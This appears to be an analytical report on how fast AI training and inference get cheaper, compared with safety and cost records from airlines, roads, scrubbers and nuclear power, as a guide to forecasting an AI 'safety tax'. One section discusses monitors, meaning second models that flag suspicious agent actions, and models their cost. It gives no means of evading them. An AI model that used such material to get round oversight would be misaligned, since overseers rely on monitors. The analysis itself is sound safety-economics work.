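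The scale result warrants caution. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to frontier scale covers about six orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and LSTMs might scale better than they did in these experiments if they were tuned as much. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

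The compute saved by other innovations may also depend on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that enlarging a network during training saves a larger share of compute as budgets grow. It recommends that researchers report whether a new method reduces compute by the same factor at every scale or by a growing one. Similar reporting would be useful for safety methods, since researchers often test them on small models, and their benefits and drawbacks may be quite different at the scale companies use.

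### Better data

Data could explain much of the gain that the small-scale experiments don't account for. The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are too similar to plausibly explain a million-fold gain, which is what 10x a year would bring over the six years between them. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain came from data. Developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic data written by other models. He thinks algorithms have recently started to contribute more.

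In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, while the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

Using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so these gains overlap too. The savings in compute don't multiply even though Patel and Han find that data and recipes contribute almost independently to test scores.

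The experiment's figure of 1.57x is well below the usual 3x, probably because the experiment was small and left out much of what developers do. It didn't include synthetic data or text written by paid experts, and most of the datasets were different selections from the same web crawl. The ten tests were also fairly easy, and different data might have worked better for coding or difficult reasoning.

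Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. If a developer filters too strictly, it has to train on the same text many times, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality. They also think compute savings understate the value of new recipes, because many of them made very large training runs possible.

### Why the estimates differ

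The table lists the main estimates. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others show how the result changes with the method.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.5x–64x |
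| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Identified innovations at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 1.8x–2.6x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models on a shared scale | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16x–57x | 2x–200x |
| Patel and Han | Small models with public data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |

Catch-up estimates are high partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without helping anyone reach a new one. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, while Scher included them because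 later developers can use existing models.

Estimates also differ in how they treat post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason step by step. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. The 2024 language-model study excludes such gains, and the two 2025 studies that use recent test scores include some of them. Reasoning also shifts some compute from training to use, so a fall in training compute can overstate the total compute saved.

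An Epoch AI essay puts the current rate of efficiency progress at around 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. This is its author's personal judgement, which he says might change from one day to the next. The estimate fits recent ones reasonably well, but it is unsuitable for forecasting the progress of a developer whose compute stays fixed. The small-scale results suggest a slower rate in that case, perhaps below 2x a year, unless data and post-training make up the difference.

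### How the biological-anchors forecast turned out

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report of 2020 is a good test of a forecast built on such trends. Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train an AI model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute needed from biological comparisons, such as the amount of calculation a human brain does while growing up. Three trends then determined when it would become affordable:

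- The compute that a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, or grow 1.32x a year.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an improvement of 1.26x to 1.41x a year.

Her chip forecast was close. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49x a year since 2023 is somewhat higher, and its older estimate of about 1.3x is almost the same as hers. Her spending forecast was within about a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about half a billion dollars to train.

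Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low by most measures. Her rates give a gain of 3x to 6x over five years, while a rate of 3x a year gives 243x. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, partly because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on useful work. Their rate of 1.7x a year would still have given only about 14x. They measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of a 2012 network, so they would have missed most gains that appear only at large scale.

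Cotra's question was about the largest training runs, so the higher rates are the more relevant comparison. Her error looks smaller at a fixed, small scale, where Patel and Han's rate of 1.57x a year gives a gain of about ten times over five years, only two or three times the gain she expected.

If the compute needed were a billion times more than anyone could afford, Cotra's chip trend and her spending trend after 2025 would close the gap in 23 years with algorithms improving 1.32x a year. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the gap would close in 12 years. Epoch AI cites a similar argument by the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks Cotra's median date of around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

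The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same three inputs in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million. Stanford's AI Index estimated that training Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, cost about $170 million, nearly five times as much. Cotra's spending forecast was therefore much better than the superforecasters'.

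The tournament's other two questions are harder to compare with what happened. The chip question was about the cheapest widely used processor, while Epoch AI's trend is for AI chips. The algorithm question was about how much more efficient ImageNet training would become relative to AlexNet, so even a perfect answer would have been weak evidence about language models.

Cotra's most accurate input was based on decades of chip prices, and her least accurate was based on a short record of progress towards an old target. The existing records for safety methods are more like that short record than the chip price data.

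## The price of running AI models

Developers pay to train a model once, but someone pays for inference every time the model is used. Most sellers charge by the token, so price per token is the easiest record to collect. It also shows the fastest improvement. Depending on the unit and the period, the price of running AI models has fallen by as much as 900x a year, barely changed, or risen by as much as 18x a year.

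### Price per token at a fixed score

Epoch AI tracked six tests of AI ability. For each test, it took the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, and found the cheapest model that reached that score at each later date. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond for $0.12 per million tokens. In Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price of reaching that score fell 40x a year, while the first and last prices alone give about 27x.

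Across all the tests and scores, prices fall by 9x to 900x a year. The median of the 21 trends is about 47x a year, which we calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices. The trends that start in 2024 are generally the fastest, at roughly 180x to 870x a year, while the earlier ones range from 9x to about 250x.

The fastest price decline covers only seven months and four models. GPT-4o scored 53 percent on GPQA-Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched that score in December for $0.12. The listed price therefore fell 62-fold, or about 53-fold on Epoch AI's fitted trend. The annual rate of nearly 900-fold assumes that the fitted trend continues for a full year. Epoch AI says it is less clear that the fastest declines will persist.

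Prices fall much more slowly when measured without holding the test score fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier and finds that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which are improvements of 1.9x and 1.6x a year. These rates count only the lower price, although a buyer who stays in the same tier also gets a better model each year.

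### Price of a test result

Reasoning models can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer because they use more tokens. To account for this, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token that any seller charged for it. They then dropped models that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell.

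| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3x (2.4–11.5) | 4.6x (2.2–9.6) | 3.2x (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3–25.9) | 4.7x (1.9–11.3) | 3.3x (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7x (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

The brackets contain 90 percent intervals. The interval for software repairs includes 1x, so those data are compatible with no fall in price.

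Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so much lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that newer models use, they have many more models per test, and their data start in April 2024, after a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The third reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which prices fall fastest in the trends that start in 2024.

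The paper makes a small error when it adjusts for hardware. It divides by 1.43, which is right if the cost of computing falls 30 percent a year, but it uses Rahman's estimate that performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave 3.5x a year on GPQA-Diamond rather than 3.2x. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 1.49x would leave 3.1x, so the conclusion of about 3x holds either way.

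The rate depends more on which models are included. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the price of achieving a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by only 1.2x a year, slower than the assumed fall in hardware costs. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also optimise for other things, such as speed. The 3x rate therefore applies to buyers who keep switching to the best-value model.

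Prices also fall faster at higher scores. On GPQA-Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest. One possible reason is that the first model to reach a high score is often built with little regard for cost, so imitations can be much cheaper. A forecaster who starts from a capability that has just appeared will measure a much faster trend than one who starts from an old capability.

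Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by 3x to 18x a year. Both trends can hold at once. If a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but a record score needs 100 times as much, the record costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. The 3x to 18x range is rough because only five to seven models per test qualify as record-setters in the paper.

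### From tokens to completed tasks

Most users want a finished piece of work, such as a repaired program. What they pay for it is

price per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

if they can recognise failures and try again.

Suppose a model uses 20,000 tokens on a task at $10 per million tokens, so each attempt costs 20 cents. A year later, token prices have fallen tenfold, to $1 per million, but the new model uses 100,000 tokens, five times as many. Each attempt now costs 10 cents, only a twofold improvement. In log points, the 2.30 fall in token price minus the 1.61 rise in token use leaves a 0.69 fall in the price per attempt.

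The success rate can matter as much as the token count. If the old model succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one succeeds 80 percent, the price per completed task falls 3.2x, from 40 cents to 12.5 cents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) includes a coding task that a model solved 47 percent of the time with little reasoning and 99 percent with more. The setting with less reasoning would have to cost less than half as much per attempt to be cheaper per completed task.

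The "price per token" is an average of very different prices. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, resends its earlier work as input at each step. Sellers charge much less for this repeated text, called cached input. In the paper's low-effort runs, cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but 27 percent of the bill, while the model's output made up under 4 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the bill. We calculate that an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. An agent that resends less of its earlier work could therefore use far fewer tokens without becoming much cheaper.

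### Did the price per task fall?

Epoch AI's more recent work tries to measure the cost of completing a task. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. According to Zhu, the underlying study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

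Zhu's own data on completed tasks are much less conclusive. Zhu multiplied each model's list price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability. The three versions of this calculation cover different months and differ somewhat in method.

| Months covered | Change in price per task (log points a year) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
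| September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The central estimates range from the price more than doubling each year to it falling by 38 percent a year. Every interval includes zero. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper.

The main problem is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them only once for each model, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu's result is therefore not evidence against a 13x fall.

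The estimated fall in the price per token also depends on the period measured. Zhu's main estimate, a fall of 0.51 log points a year, covers January 2025 to July 2026. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, mostly because Zhu took that month's prices from a different source. Starting one month later lowers it to 0.43. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall measurably from January to July 2026.

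Zhu also varied the treatment of measurement error and left out six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. Across these variations, the rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Zhu maintains that under every treatment, the central estimate shows quality-adjusted prices falling faster than the list prices of existing models. Zhu says the rate describes only these months and does not support forecasts of later ones.

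The table puts the different units side by side.

| What the price buys | Source | Yearly change | Log points of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token from the cheapest model at a fixed score | Epoch AI | Falls 9x–900x, median about 47x | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| A given level of performance, by the cheapest route | Emberson and Roodman | Falls 13x | 2.6 |
| A given test score | Gundlach and colleagues | Falls 5x–10x | 1.6 to 2.3 |
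| A token from an economy model | Du | Falls 1.9x | 0.63 |
| A token at fixed capability, averaged over the market | Zhu | Falls 1.7x | 0.51 |
| A token from the same model as before | Zhu | Falls 1.07x | 0.07 |
| A test run by the best model available | Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3x–18x | −1.1 to −2.9 |

If the price of a token falls 47x a year, it will be about 100,000 times cheaper after three years, compared with about five times cheaper if it falls 1.7x a year. Some of the gap between these estimates comes from the different periods they cover. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI did, and found that prices fell by only 0.46 to 0.84 log points a year.

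### Can longer tasks stay affordable?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that over seven years, the tasks models could do grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. Over the same period, model size grew 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens used per task grew about 100,000-fold, or 5.2x a year. He points out that forecasts based on METR's trend usually leave out what the work costs.

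Longer tasks are also worth more, so an agent's cost should be compared with a person's wages for the same work. If "a few seconds" means three seconds and "a few hours" means three hours, task length grew 3,600-fold. Tokens per hour of human work then grew about 28-fold, or 1.6x a year. Token prices have to fall at least that fast for agents to stay as affordable relative to people.

For a while, leading models' prices seem to have fallen fast enough to pass this rough test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, a fall of 2.3x a year. That was faster than the 1.6x needed to keep up with wages, but much slower than the 5.2x growth in tokens per task, so the bill for a typical frontier task would still have risen. Prices may no longer be falling fast enough to pass. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose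 slightly between January 2025 and July 2026.

Price cuts also do little for tasks that an agent usually fails. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. It needs two attempts on average for a two-hour task, four for a four-hour task and 32 for a ten-hour task. Paying a person to do the ten-hour task costs only five times as much as paying them to do the two-hour task. After a tenfold price cut, the same money buys ten times as many attempts, which adds less than seven hours to the longest task worth giving the agent. Making the agent more reliable would help much more. The calculation is too pessimistic if someone can catch mistakes early and restart from the last good step.

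Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that more training doesn't seem to remove them. It also says that there is little evidence on how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) scales, and that such training has probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models. If the 13x rate also applies to long tasks, a task that is expensive when an agent first manages it may soon become cheap.

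Hardware is also getting better suited to agents. In November 2026, Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *Publications* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6x. His index of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. The difference suggests that each unit of computing capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, though not necessarily that agents' tasks became 1.8 times cheaper. It also suggests that researchers who adjust for hardware gains using calculation speed alone may credit algorithms with some of the progress that came from chips.

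### Why price is an imperfect measure of efficiency

A seller can change a price without changing the model. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and its owner cuts the price from $4 to $2 because a competitor has appeared. Price records then show a 2x improvement, although the model needs as much computation as before.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which have little markup to cut. They divide the rate of price decline for all models by the rate for open-weight models, which gives a competition effect of about 1.15x a year on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5x on AIME. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. They also find a sudden price drop among closed models with middling science scores, which they suspect competition caused because open-weight models did not share it.

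Subsidies have a similar effect. A company that sells below cost to win customers makes its models look more efficient than they are, and the trend can reverse when the subsidy ends. Gundlach and colleagues left out models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but partial subsidies are much harder to spot. List prices also hide discounts. Zhu notes that large customers often pay less, and that one model had three different prices at release.

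Prices can also rise while efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that demand for agents may soon exceed the capacity to run them. Access to the best models would then cost more, and ordinary users would move to smaller models that keep getting better. Anyone who measured efficiency only by frontier prices would wrongly conclude that it was getting worse.

### The unit that matters for safety

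Some safety methods add model calls. For example, a monitor is a second model that reads what an agent does and flags anything suspicious. Its cost is best measured in dollars per completed task, at a fixed rate of catching bad behaviour. The safety tax is the monitor's cost as a percentage of the agent's. If all token prices fall by the same percentage, the safety tax doesn't change, just as it doesn't when chips get cheaper.

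The monitoring tax, which is the monitor's cost as a percentage of the agent's, changes if the two follow different price trends. Suppose an agent costs $10 per task and its monitor costs $2, a tax of 20 percent. A year later, a better agent costs $30 per task and produces three times as much text for the monitor to read.

- If a monitor of the same ability as last year's is still good enough, the relevant trend is the price of a fixed capability. At a fall of 5x a year, monitoring costs $2 × 3 ÷ 5 = $1.20, and the tax falls to 4 percent.
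- If the monitor has to be as capable as the agent, its cost rises with the agent's. It goes up to $6, and the tax stays at 20 percent.

The rapid fall in prices therefore helps safety only to the extent that cheap, older models can supervise expensive, newer ones. If they can't, the relevant trend is the rising cost of frontier models.

Total spending on monitoring may grow even if monitoring gets cheaper, because companies are using agents much more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, for a company that monitors everything its agents do to keep its monitoring spending constant, the price of monitoring would have to halve every month. That is a fall of about 4,000x a year, so even a fall of 900x a year would not be enough.

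## Accident rates and pollution controls in older industries

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of monitoring AI systems, but it doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Airlines, road agencies and power companies have measured deaths or pollution for decades, so their records show how fast safety can improve. Even the fastest of these improvements were much slower than those in computer chips or AI models.

### Airlines

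Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, measures airline safety by the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die in an accident or deliberate attack. MIT News' *Study* gives the worldwide figures from his 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra. We calculated the yearly rates from the middle of each period to the middle of the next.

| Period | Boardings per death | Yearly fall in risk (log points) | Time for risk to halve |
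|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 0.076 | 9 years |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 0.055 | 13 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 0.073 | 9 years |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 0.107 | 6 years |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 0.073 | 9 years |

Over the whole record, the risk fell 39-fold. This is 0.077 log points, or about 7 percent, a year, so the risk halved every nine years. Barnett calls this an aerial version of Moore's law, but the decline is much slower than Moore's law for chips and close to the median rate of 0.07 in Farmer and Lafond's cost records. Fortune (2025) points out that progress hasn't slowed, though we might expect it to as the easy fixes run out.

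The trend looks smooth partly because each figure is an average over many years. In the two safest groups of countries, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, and 123 of them were on a single flight. One more crash of that size would have nearly doubled the measured risk.

Barnett's series ends in 2022, before several large crashes. Five of the worst in 2024 and 2025, including those of Jeju Air in South Korea and Air India in Ahmedabad, killed about 580 people on board. With roughly five billion passengers a year, we would expect about 730 deaths over two years at the 2018–2022 risk, or about 515 if the risk had kept falling at its long-run rate. Smaller crashes add to the 580, so these years were probably worse than the trend and about as safe as 2018–2022. Two years is too little evidence to say the trend has changed. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, and one crash of a full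 airliner could raise it by half.

Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and the work of safety agencies for making air travel safer. Investigators find out why an accident happened, and regulators can then require every airline to fix the cause. In 1986, for example, an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The US Congress responded by requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Redesigning an aircraft can also create new hazards. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed it.

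Safety knowledge spreads slowly. In the least safe group of countries, the risk per boarding in 2018–2022 was 36.5 times that in the safest group. A gap that large would take about 47 years to close at the worldwide rate of improvement. AI safety could have a similar problem if the most careful developers improve quickly and others don't adopt their methods.

The accident rate also leaves out deaths from infections spread on planes. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately that Covid-19 transmission on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, including people who never flew. If airlines had about 16 billion boardings in 2018–2022, accidents and attacks killed about 1,200 passengers, a quarter as many. Safety tests for AI systems can also leave out some kinds of harm.

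### Roads

The record for American roads is longer, and progress was slower. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 18.65 in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023. That is an average decline of 0.026 log points a year, so the rate halved about every 27 years.

Traffic deaths have fallen much less per person than per mile driven, because Americans now drive far more. Deaths per 100,000 people fell from a peak of 30.8 in 1937 to 13.4 in 2023, a halving time of about 72 years. Growing use of AI could similarly offset improvements in model safety.

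Most of the recent progress came between 1965 and 2014. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics reports 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles in 1965 and 1.5 in 2000. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities for the First Half* gives a rate of 1.08 for 2014. Over those 49 years, the rate fell by 0.032 log points a year, halving about every 21 years.

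Progress stopped after 2014, following half a century of steady improvement. The rate rose to 1.19 by 2016, and NHTSA (2026) estimates that it was 1.10 in 2025, slightly worse than in 2014. Extending the 1965–2014 trend would have given a forecast of 0.76 for 2025. The estimated rate was about 45 percent higher, which amounts to roughly 11,500 additional deaths that year.

The rate is falling again. It fell by 0.079 log points in 2025, as fast as the long-run airline trend, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. But the first quarter is usually safer than the rest of the year, and the rate was also 0.99 in the first quarter of 2014. The National Safety Council counts deaths by different criteria and reports higher rates (1.30 for 2024, compared with NHTSA's 1.19), but its figures also show no net improvement between 2015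 and 2024.

Regulation and redesign helped bring the death rate down. The National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause* describes how seat belts, padded dashboards and other features became mandatory in the late 1960s. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports growing evidence that newer safety technology also makes roads safer. But the death rate rose even as cars gained such technology, so something else must have offset its effect. Smart Cities Dive cites research from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety on the harm caused by speeding, distracted driving and aggressive driving. Such driving may explain the jump in deaths that began in 2020, but the rate was already rising in 2015.

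In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drive less carefully in safer cars, which cancels the benefit and shifts some of the deaths to pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that deaths per mile fell 64 percent between 1975 and 2024, which suggests that less careful driving offset at most part of the benefit. Companies might respond similarly to safer AI models, by giving them riskier tasks or checking their work less.

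### Scrubbers and other pollution controls

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A scrubber removes most of the sulphur dioxide by bringing the exhaust gas into contact with a mixture of limestone and water. Scrubbers closely parallel the AI safety tax because they add to the cost of a power station without producing electricity.

*Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) measured how the cost of scrubbers changed with experience. It used engineering studies from different years, adjusted to describe the same job of removing 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal. The cost of building a scrubber fell by 11 percent with each doubling of worldwide capacity. For selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove nitrogen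 oxides, the figure was 12 percent. These learning rates are within the usual range for products that people buy without regulation requiring it.

If capacity doubled every five years, scrubber construction costs fell by 0.023 log points a year. The expected cost of running a scrubber fell faster, by 40 percent in 13 years, or 0.039 log points a year.

The expected running cost of SCR fell by over 80 percent in a similar period, but this overstates the improvement. Early studies assumed that a catalyst would last only a year, because manufacturers guaranteed no more than that. When catalysts turned out to last much longer, the cost estimates dropped sharply. The 2004 paper's learning rate for SCR running costs was 28 percent, which it called an upper bound at best. *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) put the rate at 13 percent.

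The 2007 paper also shows that costs rose before they fell. The first commercial scrubbers and SCR systems performed poorly and broke down more often than expected, which raised both construction and running costs. Costs rose in this way for at least four of the seven technologies in the study. Published learning rates often omit this rise because they start from the cost of the first working systems and ignore the lower estimates made before any were built. The researchers allowed for it in their carbon capture forecasts by assuming that costs would start falling below current estimates only after companies had built 3 to 10 gigawatts of capacity. Early estimates of the safety tax for AI may be too low for the same reason if they come from laboratory prototypes.

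These learning rates also leave out improvements in how well scrubbers work. Scrubbers historically removed about 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide, and by 2004 the best removed 98 or 99 percent. The share that escaped therefore fell five- to tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 or 2 percent. If this took 20 years, the share fell by 0.08 to 0.12 log points a year, several times faster than construction costs fell. The failure rate of AI safety methods may also fall much faster than their cost.

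Regulation drove most of this progress because power companies had little reason to buy scrubbers otherwise. Japan and Germany required strict control of nitrogen oxides in the 1970s and 1980s, and their power companies installed selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems. American rules were looser, and no American coal plant had an SCR system until 1993. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated more invention in sulphur dioxide control than public research spending did.

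American companies learned from plants abroad that cheaper SCR designs would work. Their engineers had planned cautious, expensive designs because American coal contained more sulphur. But the savings won't continue indefinitely, as Rubin and colleagues cite evidence that learning usually levels off after 30 to 40 years.

### Do regulators overestimate the cost of safety?

Regulators usually have to estimate the cost of a safety rule before anyone has complied with it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared such estimates with later studies of what 25 rules actually cost. Most were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The researchers generally counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it.

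| Regulators' estimate of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Regulators overestimated total costs far more often than they underestimated them. (The abstract of the 1999 version gives six underestimates, but that figure is for unit costs.) Actual costs were lower partly because companies often removed less pollution than expected. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply, so workers got less protection.

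Unit costs are a better guide to whether safety became cheaper, and the evidence on them is mixed. The US Environmental Protection Agency overestimated unit costs for three rules and underestimated them for four. State and foreign agencies overestimated them for six of seven rules. Regulators also overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which let companies look for the cheapest solution.

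Sulphur dioxide is the best-known case. Before a 1990 law introduced permits, industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but a permit for one ton later sold for about $150. Scrubbers typically removed 95 percent of the pollution instead of the expected 80 to 85 percent. Power companies also found they could burn far more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had thought possible, and railway deregulation made that coal cheaper to transport.

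The sample isn't representative, since it includes only rules that someone had studied afterwards. It also has a far higher share of incentive-based rules than regulators normally issue. Still, it suggests that forecasts of the AI safety tax could be too high if developers are free to find cheaper methods. If a developer reports a low cost, we also need to know how much the spending improved safety.

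### Nuclear power

Harrington and colleagues contrast safety rules with public construction projects, which usually cost more than planned. Nuclear power stations are more like the construction projects. In *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler studied a programme whose conditions should have helped to keep costs down. A single state-owned utility built dozens of similar reactors under stable regulation, yet he estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of capacity roughly tripled from the first to the last. He called this "negative learning", because costs rose as the builders gained experience.

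In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus disputed that this was typical, using the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, reactors begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those begun in 1967. But French costs rose by only 2 to 4 percent a year, Japanese costs were fairly stable after 1980, and South Korean costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

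The two studies' results for France differ partly because they used different data. Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from the utility's yearly spending, while Lovering and her co-authors had figures that the French national auditor published in 2012. Grubler, Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman replied in 2017 that the newer study leaves out interest during construction, which hides much of the cost of delays. They also objected that the South Korean figures lacked independent verification. South Korea is therefore some evidence that reactor costs can fall, but basing a forecast on it would be risky.

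Stricter safety rules explain only part of the rise in American reactor construction costs. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, regulators required changes to reactors already under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings, which keep radioactive material from escaping, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only partly responsible.

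A rule that adds 50 percent to the cost of a reactor and cuts the chance of a meltdown tenfold may be an excellent use of money, even though it looks like a setback in the cost record.

### The rates compared

The table puts these records in the same units. A negative number means that costs rose or safety got worse.

| What changed | Period | Improvement (log points a year) | Time to halve | Main causes |
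|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline death risk per boarding, worldwide | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | 0.077 | 9 years | Accident investigation, technology, training |
| US road deaths per mile | 1923–2023 | 0.026 | 27 years | Vehicle design, regulation |
| US road deaths per mile | 1965–2014 | 0.032 | 21 years | Vehicle design, regulation |
| US road deaths per mile | 2014–2025 | −0.002 | None | Probably riskier driving |
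| Scrubber construction cost | From 1976 | About 0.023, if capacity doubled every five years | 30 years | Regulation, research, experience |
| Expected scrubber running cost | 13 years | 0.039 | 18 years | Better processes, less labour |
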